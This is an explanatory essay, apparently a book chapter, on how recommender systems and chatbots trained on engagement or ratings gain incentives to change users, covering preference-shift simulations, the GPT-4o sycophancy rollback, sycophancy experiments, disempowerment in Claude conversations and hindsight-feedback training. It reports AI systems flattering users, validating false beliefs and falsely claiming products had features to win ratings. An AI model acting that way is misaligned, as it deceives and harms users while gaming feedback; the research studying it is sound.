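For plans of two or more items, the totals in the last column include clickbait as the final item. A recommender that replans after every item never reaches that final item, so it shows the reader only news. Over ten items she gives 60, compared with 17 under the one-step recommender, which shows her one piece of clickbait and then nine news items that she no longer trusts.

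This works even if the loss of trust is small, but the loss has to come quickly. If a disillusioned reader gave news 5.9 instead of 1, a two-step plan would score 13.9 with clickbait first and still 14 with news first, because the recommender can show the clickbait later. If the reader took thirty items to notice that the headlines were misleading her, the loss would come too late to affect the score of a plan that covered only the next ten items.

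In this example, a recommender rewarded by final evaluation avoids clickbait at every horizon. After a single item, a reader who saw clickbait is disillusioned and rates it 0, while a reader who saw news rates the news 6.

Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that its test succeeded. Wang and Feng instead propose correcting the value of a click without changing the horizon. They estimate how likely a user would be to click from the title and cover alone, and reduce its influence on the ranking. If this took 3 points off the clickbait's score, even a one-step recommender would choose the news.

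### When a longer horizon makes habits pay

A time horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may encourage other harmful behaviour. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that stops misleading people about single items and starts encouraging addiction, which takes many steps to establish and many more before it increases the reward.

Suppose the system has a third kind of item, a cliffhanger that nags the reader to come back for the next part. She finds these annoying and gives each one 3. After five in a row she has formed a habit, and from then on she gives 9 to whatever the feed shows her. Over $H$ items this plan earns

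$$5 \times 3 + 9(H-5) = 9H - 30,$$

while news with clickbait at the end earns $6H + 2$. The cliffhangers win once $H$ reaches 11.

With these numbers, a recommender that plans between two and ten items ahead always starts with news. With a shorter horizon it starts with clickbait, and with a longer one it starts with cliffhangers. A designer who knew all this could choose a horizon of five, but real designers don't know the numbers or all the ways a feed can change people.

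There may also be no safe range of planning horizons. If the reader takes thirty items to lose trust in clickbait, a recommender that plans up to thirty items ahead can do no better than to start with clickbait. At any longer horizon the cliffhangers score highest, so news never comes first. A single horizon is a very blunt control for a feed with many possible kinds of influence, each with its own timing.

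As with Bob's feed, a reward based on the reader's later judgement would stop the cliffhangers only if she ended up minding how they had affected her. Carroll and colleagues say it is an open empirical question whether recommenders in use find harmful long-term strategies like this.

### Long plans from a one-step system

A recommender that chooses only the next item offers less protection against long-term influence if the company measures success over a longer period. Carroll and colleagues cite YouTube's 2016 system, which chose each video by its predicted effect on the watch time of the whole session.

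The clickbait example shows how such a system can learn to act as if it planned ahead. The first version predicts only the next response, so it shows clickbait to trusting readers. Engineers then use its logs to train a second version, which predicts the reader's total for the rest of a ten-item session and picks the item with the highest prediction. In the logs, readers who saw clickbait first gave it 8 and then gave 1 to each of the other nine items, a total of 17. A few trusting readers happened to get news first. They gave it 6, then gave 8 to clickbait and 1 to each of the remaining eight items, a total of 22. The second version therefore shows news first. Showing news also leads to a higher total at every later position except the last, so one round of retraining produces the best ten-step plan, although the program only ever chooses the next item.

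The recommender takes longer to find the cliffhanger habit. Suppose sessions last twenty items and the logs include a few readers who happened to see five cliffhangers in a row. The fifth led straight to a long run of 9s, so the next version shows a fifth cliffhanger to anyone who has seen four. The version trained on its logs also shows a fourth to anyone who has seen three. Each round of training moves the pattern one cliffhanger earlier, and after five rounds the recommender shows a first cliffhanger to readers who have seen none.

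This is policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Collecting logs measures how well the current policy does over the long run, and choosing the item with the highest prediction improves on that policy. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining converges on the policy that is best for the long-term measure. The system would then be optimizing over the longest horizon in the metric, even if each choice looks short-sighted.

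They also explain why the argument may fail in practice. Long-term effects are hard to predict, users and content keep changing, and real services filter and reorder the recommender's choices to add variety. Nobody had yet studied how much these factors weaken the effect. Even so, a company that retrains on session time can't assume its system has only a one-step incentive.

### A simulated feed that moves its users

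In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used simulated users to test whether a long-horizon recommender would shift people's preferences to get more engagement. They chose simulation because nobody can observe a real user's preferences directly, and testing harmful recommenders on real people would be risky.

The simulation represents each user's preference and each item of content as a direction. Engagement is higher the closer the two directions are. At each of ten steps, the user sees a selection of items and tends to choose those that match her preference. Her preference then moves towards one that she expects the feed to satisfy more easily, though she also gives weight to her current preference.

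Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users who all started with similar preferences but would choose more predictably if their preferences moved to either of two other regions of the preference space. A recommender could therefore earn more engagement by moving them there. They compared a one-step recommender with one that planned over the long term, then trained both again with a modified objective. This objective scored the items each user chose by her preferences at the time, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that picked at random, and it weighted the three scores equally. They treat the last set of preferences as a rough stand-in for how hers would have changed without the system.

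| Preferences used for scoring | One-step | Long-term | One-step, modified objective | Long-term, modified objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement, the real-time measure, by about 31 per cent, but the same choices had slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial preferences. The long-term recommender had driven users into a small region of the space, and the one-step recommender had pushed them the same way to a lesser degree. The modified objective reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent and left users much closer to where they started.

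The table has no row for the users' final preferences. The long-term recommender had moved users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy, so they might well have approved of its choices at the end. The study is evidence of a conflict between real-time scores and users' earlier preferences, but it does not show how users would have judged the choices later.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues could look up users' true preferences in their simulation, but a company could not. They therefore also trained a model to infer preferences from 10,000 simulated sessions, using only the items on offer and the choices users made. When they trained recommenders on this model, it still ranked the modified recommender above the unmodified one. Its estimate of the combined score was nearly right for the modified recommender (15.15, against a true score of 15.52) but more than double the true score for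 the unmodified one (7.17, against 3.36). A company relying on these estimates would therefore underestimate how poorly the unmodified recommender performed.

The study shows that a standard training method can find and exploit an opportunity to change people's preferences, but it does not show that real feeds offer one. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues chose a set-up in which the incentive to change preferences would have an effect, and they took their rule for how preferences change from economic theory rather than from observed users. They warn that real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, and that modelling these may take far more data. A drawback of their modified objective is that it would also penalise a feed that got someone interested in astronomy.

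### Engagement without a change of mind

The simulated users chose according to their preferences, apart from some randomness. Real people often click on things they don't want to spend time on when they think about it. A feed can therefore serve someone badly even if their preferences never change.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants to benefit its users but can observe only their engagement. Each user has impulsive preferences and reflective ones, and the reflective ones define what is good for her. In the model, users can have long sessions from which they get very little. A platform can also make changes that steadily raise engagement until users suddenly quit.

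An example much simpler than their model produces both results. A woman opens an app to read her messages, which is worth 10 to her on reflection. Each further item she views subtracts 1 from that value, because she would rather be doing something else. After every item, including the messages, there is a fixed chance that she impulsively views another.

| Chance of carrying on | Average items per session | Value to her on reflection |
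|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 12.5 | −1.5 |

At first, every change that makes the feed harder to put down looks like a success. At 0.92, an average session leaves the user worse off than if she hadn't opened the app, so in a reflective moment she deletes the app and her engagement falls to zero.

A recommender with a long enough horizon would count the visits it loses when a user leaves, so it would stop just short of driving her away. She breaks even when her chance of carrying on after each item is 10 in 11, which gives an average of 11 items. The best policy for long-term engagement therefore keeps her just below that level, so the company retains her but she gets almost no value from the app.

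More engagement can also be good for her. If the platform improves its content so that each further item adds 1 to the session's value for her instead of subtracting 1, a session of ten items is worth 19. Raising the chance of carrying on from 0.8 to 0.9 then increases the value from 14 to 19, whereas before it reduced the value from 6 to 1. The number of items per session is the same in both cases, so a company that looks only at that number cannot tell them apart. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan conclude more generally that whether more engagement makes users happier depends on how the platform changes its content to get it.

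As with the cruise passenger's desserts, a rule against influence would not help her. Carroll and colleagues describe their work as extending this model from conflicting preferences to changing ones. They drop its assumption that one set of preferences takes priority.

### Asking people what they wanted to see

One way to learn what people want on reflection is to ask them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with active users of Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each user, they collected the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen and, at the same time, the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about both sets in random order.

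The ranking showed people more emotional tweets, particularly those expressing anger or hostility towards the other political side. Readers said the political tweets it chose made them feel worse about their opponents. They did not prefer the algorithm's choices of political tweets, but they generally preferred its choices overall, so engagement carried some information about what they wanted.

Milli and colleagues also considered a feed that ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. It would contain less anger and hostility, but might also show people fewer tweets from their political opponents. People can sincerely prefer not to hear from opponents, so ranking by their more reflective answers does not necessarily make them better informed.

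These survey answers are more considered than clicks, but they are still real-time judgements, because users were rating tweets they had just read, in much the same state of mind as when they read them. The survey does not measure what users will think after a year of using the feed, when the feed may have changed what they care about.

The distinction matters most when the feed changes the person. The table compares the likely scores for some of the examples so far.

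| | Click or viewing time | Survey straight after the item | Survey a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | High | Low | Low |
| Dull language lessons that pay off | Low | Low | High |
| Conspiracy videos that convert the viewer | Low, then high | Low, then high | High |

A survey given right after viewing corrects the score for clickbait, because the reader has by then seen what was behind the headline. It does not correct the score for the language lessons, because their benefit comes later. It also doesn't prevent Bob's conversion. Natural Bob would say that he hated the first conspiracy video, but influenced Bob would say, after careful thought, that he valued all the others. A recommender trained to maximise such answers over a long horizon would therefore have the same incentive to change him as one trained on his clicks.

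A service could instead ask people months later whether they were glad they had spent the time. This would be closer to final evaluation and would share its weaknesses, including people's tendency to ignore how long an experience lasted when they judge it from memory. The answers would also be hard to use for training, because someone who regrets a month of scrolling can rarely say which of several thousand items she regrets. The service would have to infer that from many people's answers.

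A fair comparison of the methods would have to assign users at random to feeds ranked by clicks, immediate surveys or later verdicts, and then collect all three measures from everyone. Each feed would probably do well on the measure it was trained on. The experimenters would also need to reach people who had stopped using the service, because if a feed drives away those who most regret using it, a survey of the remaining users will make it look better than it is.

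## Chatbots trained on users' ratings

A chatbot user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single reply, much as a survey shown straight after an item in a feed rates that item. The rating resembles a final evaluation because the user has already read the reply. But someone who has been talking to the chatbot for six months may have given several hundred of these ratings along the way without being asked to evaluate the six months as a whole.

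Suppose a woman quarrels with her brother and asks a chatbot who was wrong. The chatbot can agree with her or ask how her brother saw the quarrel. The table gives invented ratings, from 0 to 10, for its first reply.

| | Just after reading it | At the end of that evening's conversation | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply that agrees with her | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Reply that questions her account | 5 | 7 | 7 |

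Whether a rating is final depends on where the designer decides that the interaction ends. If the interaction is a single reply, the first column is the final rating. If it is the evening's conversation, the first column is a real-time rating and the second is final. If it lasts three months, the first two columns are both real-time ratings, and even the third is one if the interaction lasts another thirty years. A system learns to agree with her if it is trained on the first column and to question her if it is trained on the second.

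The final-reward objective and something very close to the real-time one are the two ends of a range. Suppose $H$ replies fall into blocks of $m$ replies each, and the person rates all the replies in a block when the block ends. The total is then

$$U_m(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_{e(t)}}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad e(t) = m\left\lceil \frac{t+1}{m} \right\rceil,$$

where $e(t)$ marks the end of the block that contains step $t$. With $m = H$ there is one block, and this is the final-reward objective. With $m = 1$, each reply gets its rating from the self who has just read it. The real-time objective differs only in using the self who is about to read it.

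That small difference matters if one reply is enough to change someone. Under the real-time objective, Bob was protected at short horizons because natural Bob objected to his first piece of conspiracy content. If Bob instead rates each piece after seeing it, influenced Bob rates the first one too, so a single exposure scores +100, compared with 10 for inaction. A chatbot that looks only one reply ahead can therefore still gain by changing the person, if it can do so within that reply.

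### One training method, two descriptions

Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to two different objectives, depending on what they count as a step. If each token (a word or part of a word) is a step, then one reply is a whole interaction. The rater judges the reply after reading all of it, so the training resembles the final-reward objective. Carroll and colleagues admit that this stretches the idea of a changing preference, because it treats every word as a chance to change the reader's mind about the reply.

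If a step is a whole reply, the same training resembles a one-step objective, because it counts only the rating of the next reply. In a long conversation, the chatbot then plans afresh after each message and considers only its next reply. The objective therefore doesn't favor using ten replies to make the user dependent for a benefit in the eleventh.

Training a chatbot on whole conversations would come close to the real-time objective if users rated every reply, and to the final-reward objective if they gave a single rating at the end. With a single rating, the chatbot could use its earlier replies to influence the user's state of mind when they judge the whole conversation.

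Whether a rating is a real-time or final-outcome evaluation also depends on who gives it. In standard RLHF, annotators compare replies to questions that other people may have asked. Carroll and colleagues suppose that an annotator starts each comparison in the same state of mind, perhaps one set by written guidelines, and forms an opinion while reading. The reply has no later consequences for him, so his rating comes at the end of his experience. The woman who asked the question still has to apologise to her brother the next day, so she rates the same reply before most of its consequences.

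When an annotator does the rating, the system's direct incentive is to influence him rather than the user. The same reply may influence both, since one that convinces an annotator that the brother was at fault would probably convince her too. Agreement with her doesn't flatter the annotator, though, so he may find it easier to mark down a reply that merely takes her side. But he knows less about her family than she does, and he never learns how the advice turned out.

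### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, for which the reward directly included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users too much. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

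By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was not what it wanted. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation the next day and the longer one on 2 May.

According to the longer post, the reward in training combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI had found each change beneficial by itself.

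Changes that look harmless separately can alter the result together. Suppose a balanced reply scores 7 on the main reward signal and 6 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 8. If the thumbs ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the balanced reply scores $7 - w$ overall and the flattering one $6 + 2w$, so the flattering reply wins once $w$ exceeds one third. A change that gives the thumbs ratings a fifth of the weight leaves the balanced reply ahead by 6.8 to 6.4. If a second change adds another fifth, the flattering reply wins by 6.8 to 6.6, although neither change would have been enough alone.

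These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's favoured explanation has the same form. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. It calls this an early assessment. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

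The first post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is less cautious. It states that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that this made the model overly supportive. Neither post reports results from training the same update without the thumbs signal, which would have tested the signal's effect directly. OpenAI also does not say what its primary signal consists of, so that signal may include ratings that people gave just after reading.

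OpenAI is more certain about its own testing. Its standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more worried about its changed tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

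The A/B test was a weak check on this update. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two responses side by side, and patterns of use. The thumbs ratings had also helped to train the model. If users tend to reward agreement, both a more useful model and one that is merely more agreeable will do well in such a test. The testers' judgement was imprecise, but it was a different measure from the one that training had raised.

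Patterns of use also cover a longer period than ratings of single replies. If a company keeps whichever chatbot version people return to most often, it selects for effects that build up over days or weeks, as retraining a recommender on session time does.

OpenAI does not report that the people who liked the update in the test later changed their minds. The episode therefore shows that users' immediate ratings conflicted with the developer's judgement, but it gives little evidence of what those users would have concluded after a month.

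### Higher ratings and firmer convictions

Restoring the old version of GPT-4o did not remove sycophancy, because the old version had it too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases on average.

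Across a wider set of questions, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. For open-ended questions, this rate covers only replies that clearly took a side. Of the replies to the 3,027 requests for general advice, that left a median of 885 per model, so the figure doesn't show how often the models flatter users overall. The tests took place between March and August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

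Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the author of one of four such posts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

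The table shows how much higher or lower the sycophantic groups scored, as estimated in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict, with the reply's tone varied | Imagined conflict, with the reply's stated author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
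| Rating of the response's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The researchers also read the messages participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Three quarters of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received endorsement.

People thus gave higher ratings to the replies that left them surer of themselves. These are the conditions for an influence incentive in a system trained on such ratings, because the replies that are rated higher also change the people who rate them. The experiments cannot establish whether this change raises the ratings. Participants may simply enjoy agreement and would have rated it highly even if their view of the quarrel had not changed. Under Carroll and colleagues' broad definition, the incentive exists either way.

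The size of the effect is harder to interpret than its direction, because there was no neutral group. According to a preprint of the same study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version of the chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Part of the difference in conviction may therefore come from the second chatbot making people feel guilty, and part of the difference in ratings from people disliking its verdict. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as agreement.

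All four measures in the table are immediate, because participants filled in the questionnaire right after reading the reply or finishing the chat. The question about asking again concerns the future, but participants answered it just after being told they were right. Nobody asked them a month later whether they had made up with the other person or were glad of the advice.

Asking people to judge more carefully might not help much. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and in the preprint they mentioned objectivity about as often for the sycophantic version as for the other. In the second experiment, participants who thought the adviser more objective were also more affected by its endorsement. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's perspective, so raters had little to show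 them what was missing.

The second experiment also shows that ratings can change without a detectable change in influence, so a low rating does not mean that a reply had no effect on someone's views. The researchers showed participants the same reply but told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Participants rated the reply 0.64 points higher when they believed a person had written it, but the label made no detectable difference to how much the reply affected their view of the quarrel.

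### When users seem to have acted on the advice

Conversations with a deployed chatbot provide something closer to a later judgement, because some users come back and report what happened. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where both lead authors work. It looked for three forms of what it calls disempowerment potential: a conversation might distort a user's beliefs about reality, the user might hand over her moral judgements to the chatbot, or she might hand over actions that depend on her values, such as writing to a former partner.

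Severe cases were rare. Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives rates of 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. A language model classified the conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95 per cent of its labels were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient standard on such a short scale.

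To study users' ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up in each category with the share in the whole sample. They also identified conversations with signs that the potential had become real, such as a user adopting a false belief and acting on it, or sending a message the chatbot had drafted and then regretting it.

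| What the conversation might distort | Thumbs-up where there was moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up where there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The middle column mostly contains immediate judgements. Users who asked for a verdict on their partner, or for the exact words to send, liked getting them. The pattern held across subjects, so it does not simply reflect higher ratings for conversations about relationships. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

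The lower two rows of the last column resemble the reversal in the third month of the quarrel with the brother. Users wrote comments such as "I should have listened to my own intuition" after sending a message that the chatbot had drafted. The data can't show whether people who act on such advice generally come to regret it. Sharma and colleagues note that the signs they looked for often include regret, which explains the low ratings. Suppose 1,000 people send a drafted message, and 900 are pleased with the result while 100 are sorry. If 20 of the sorry ones return to the conversation and complain, the classifier may count those 20. The 900 would not meet its criteria, because people who are content to have sent a message show no sign that it conflicted with their values.

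The study also compares ratings from different people. The low ratings come from conversations in which something had already gone wrong, and the high ones from other conversations, so the study doesn't track whether users who first approved of a conversation later regretted it. In its summary, Anthropic describes a gap between how users see these exchanges in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. Measuring that gap would require both ratings from the same user, including users who never came back on their own.

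The top row is more troubling for the hope that a later judgement will correct an immediate one. Users who had adopted false beliefs, and seemed to have acted on them, still rated their conversations above average. Some had come to believe that intelligence agencies were watching them. They cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most said they still held their beliefs and expressed no regret. These cases resemble Bob's feed, but the users are real and the chatbot changed what they believed, perhaps without changing what they wanted. If they were asked to judge the whole experience, they would do so while still believing that the chatbot had shown them the truth.

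Waiting for consequences therefore helps only when the person learns something from them. Someone who sends a former partner an offensive message gets an angry reply within the hour, but someone who believes that hidden enemies control events can reconcile almost any evidence with that belief, including the objections of friends.

The high ratings could also be taken at face value. Users in these conversations were seldom passive. They asked "what should I do?" or "write this for me", and usually accepted what they got. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, which people could endorse on reflection as well as in the moment. By their definition, deferring to an adviser disempowers people only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that conflict with their values. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether a user is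 glad to have handed over a decision or has not yet seen the harm it will do.

### From ratings to a trained model

High ratings for a kind of reply do not guarantee that training will produce more of it. Developers usually take the reward from a preference model, which is a reward function fitted to people's choices between responses. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models favoured disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such replies, sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had another model mark which ones were disempowering.

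They then applied best-of-$N$ sampling, which takes $N$ responses and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. A larger $N$ gives the preference model more influence over the result. Suppose $N = 4$ and each response independently has a 30 per cent chance of being disempowering. A preference model that always avoided disempowering responses would keep one only when all four were disempowering, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time. A model that always chose them when it could would keep one 76 per cent of the time, and an indifferent model would do so 30 per cent of the time.

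Selecting replies by the real preference model's scores changed the rate of disempowering replies very little, much as with the indifferent model. Anthropic had trained the real model to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, so it did not reproduce users' raw thumbs ratings, which tended to favour disempowering replies, but it did not correct that tendency either. Its training evidently did not treat leaving people to make their own decisions as part of harmlessness, at least on these prompts.

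If training on ratings were pushing chatbots in this direction, disempowerment potential should grow. It did grow in the thumbs sample between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply from about June 2025, and it also grew within the riskiest subjects. The rise followed the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to the models. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. They may also have pressed thumbs-down less often about code or arithmetic as models made fewer obvious mistakes, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. Anthropic adds that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models.

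### Giving more weight to the longer term

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would revise how it collects feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, and said it would block a launch over unmeasured concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. In the same post as the promise about long-term satisfaction, it announced that users would be able to steer ChatGPT with real-time feedback. These two plans are compatible only if OpenAI has a way to settle conflicts between them, and it did not describe one.

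A developer that blocks the launch of a model users like puts its own judgement above theirs. This is easy to defend when the model encourages rash decisions, but harder when users want more warmth than the company thinks they should have. Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their own values, so a chatbot that replaces a user's values with its own, even with good intentions, also risks disempowering that user.

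Anthropic wrote in 2026 that its safeguards work mainly on one exchange at a time and may miss patterns that develop over many. It proposed studying these patterns in individual users and teaching people to notice when they are giving up their own judgement. Both companies are therefore considering a larger $m$ in the formula above, which means fewer verdicts that each cover more of what came before.

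A larger $m$ helps with the woman who quarrelled with her brother, because by the third month she knows how the agreeable reply harmed her. It doesn't help with the user who became convinced in January that his neighbours were spying on him. If the company asks him in December how the year went, he may well credit the chatbot with warning him.

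## Advice rated before and after its results are known

A user who presses thumbs-up on a chatbot's advice has usually not acted on it yet, so her rating is partly a forecast. The chatbot's words influence that forecast, so training on such ratings can reward the chatbot for making its advice sound promising, whether or not the advice turns out well. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes training instead on hindsight feedback, which people give after they have seen the consequences of the advice.

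In one test case, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution, which gives a very sharp picture. The shop's chatbot can see the product details, but the customer can't. Option A costs $1,860 and option C costs $1,438, and both have 8K. Option B costs $1,010, but its details don't list a resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended B and assured the customer that it had 8K, while one trained on hindsight feedback recommended C.

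Suppose that B does not have 8K, and that the customer values an 8K television at $2,000 and any other at $500. She is 95 per cent sure that whatever the chatbot tells her is true.

| Chatbot's advice | What she expects to gain before buying | What she gains |
|---|---|---|
| B has 8K and is the cheapest (false) | $915 | −$510 |
| C is the cheapest that has 8K (true) | $487 | $562 |

She expects a net gain from B of 0.95 × $2,000 + 0.05 × $500 − $1,010 = $915. If her rating follows her expected gain, the false assurance is ahead by $428 before the purchase, but the true advice is ahead by $1,072 afterward.

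### Foresight value and expected hindsight value

Liang and colleagues separate what a person wants from the rest of her state of mind. Let $w$ stand for her preferences and $z$ for everything else, including her beliefs and mood after the conversation. Let $EU(s, z; w)$ be the total discounted reward she can expect over the next $N$ steps if the situation is really $s$ and she acts on $z$. The foresight value of the conversation is then

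$$\overrightarrow{V}(z; w) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s, z; w)\right],$$

where $b(s \mid z)$ is the probability she gives to each possible situation. The expected hindsight value is

$$\overleftarrow{V}(z; w) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\left[EU(s, z; w)\right],$$

where $P^W$ gives the probabilities of a world model, a program that predicts what will happen.

In the foresight value, $z$ affects both what the customer buys and how well she expects the purchase to turn out, whereas in the expected hindsight value it affects only what she buys. If a false assurance leads her to buy B, the hindsight value includes the bad purchase, but the chatbot can't raise that value just by making her more hopeful. This works only if the conversation can't influence the world model, so Liang and colleagues suggest leaving it out of the world model's prompt.

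The expected hindsight value is still a forecast, since the system estimates it before anything has happened. But the chatbot cannot inflate this forecast by what it tells the customer.

### From advice to training

Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences, because letting real people act on bad advice raises practical and ethical problems. Their method has five steps:

1. A simulated customer with a fixed requirement consults the chatbots of two shops, which give different advice about the same three products.
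2. The customer reasons about the advice and chooses one of the products or none.
3. The world model supplies the outcome, such as whether the chosen product has the required feature.
4. The customer considers the conversations and the outcomes, and picks the shop with the better service.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give advice of the preferred kind.

For comparison, they trained other chatbots on choices made without step 3.

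The researchers used two main training methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) fits a reward function to the customer's choices, then has the chatbot generate new replies and adjusts it towards those with a higher reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the chatbot directly on the recorded pairs of replies. The researchers also varied whether the customer received limited information about the outcome at step 3 (partial hindsight) or all of it (oracle hindsight).

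The fourth step differs from the definition of hindsight value, which depends only on outcomes, because the simulated customer can also consider the conversation. A chatbot could therefore still get a higher rating by being pleasant.

### Satisfaction and utility in the experiments

The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In the main experiments, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and also served as the world model. Liang and colleagues tested advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. For each domain, they used 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,200 separate test scenarios.

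They rescaled satisfaction ratings from a five-point scale to run from −1 to 1. Utility was −1 if the customer bought something that lacked the required feature and 0 if she bought nothing. If she bought something suitable, utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid. The shopping results for Llama-2-7B were as follows:

| Training method and feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
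|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of the customers bought an unsuitable product, because every other result scores 0 or more. Yet the same chatbot's satisfaction score was equivalent to 4.9 out of 5. Partial hindsight lowered satisfaction to about 3.8 out of 5 and made utility positive. For restaurants and courses, immediate feedback also raised initial satisfaction and lowered utility.

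Some of this improvement follows from the design of the test. Utility depends mainly on whether the product has the required feature, and a rater who judges after the outcome is known has learned whether it does. The outcome of advice about a quarrel or a career is rarely so easy to check.

A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), measured how training on immediate ratings had changed the chatbots' claims. The table shows the share of Llama-3-8B's replies that claimed a product had the feature the customer wanted.

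| What the chatbot's product details contained | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also used the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers to estimate what it treated as true. They concluded that training had mainly weakened the link between those estimates and the model's claims, and had done less to make the estimates wrong. This is consistent with immediate ratings having rewarded the claims themselves.

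Liang and colleagues tested the trained models on 200 participants recruited online. They randomly assigned each participant to a version of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could keep or return the product.

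| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same ratings before the outcome was known, so those ratings were not useful for judging which had served people better. Their later ratings differed clearly.

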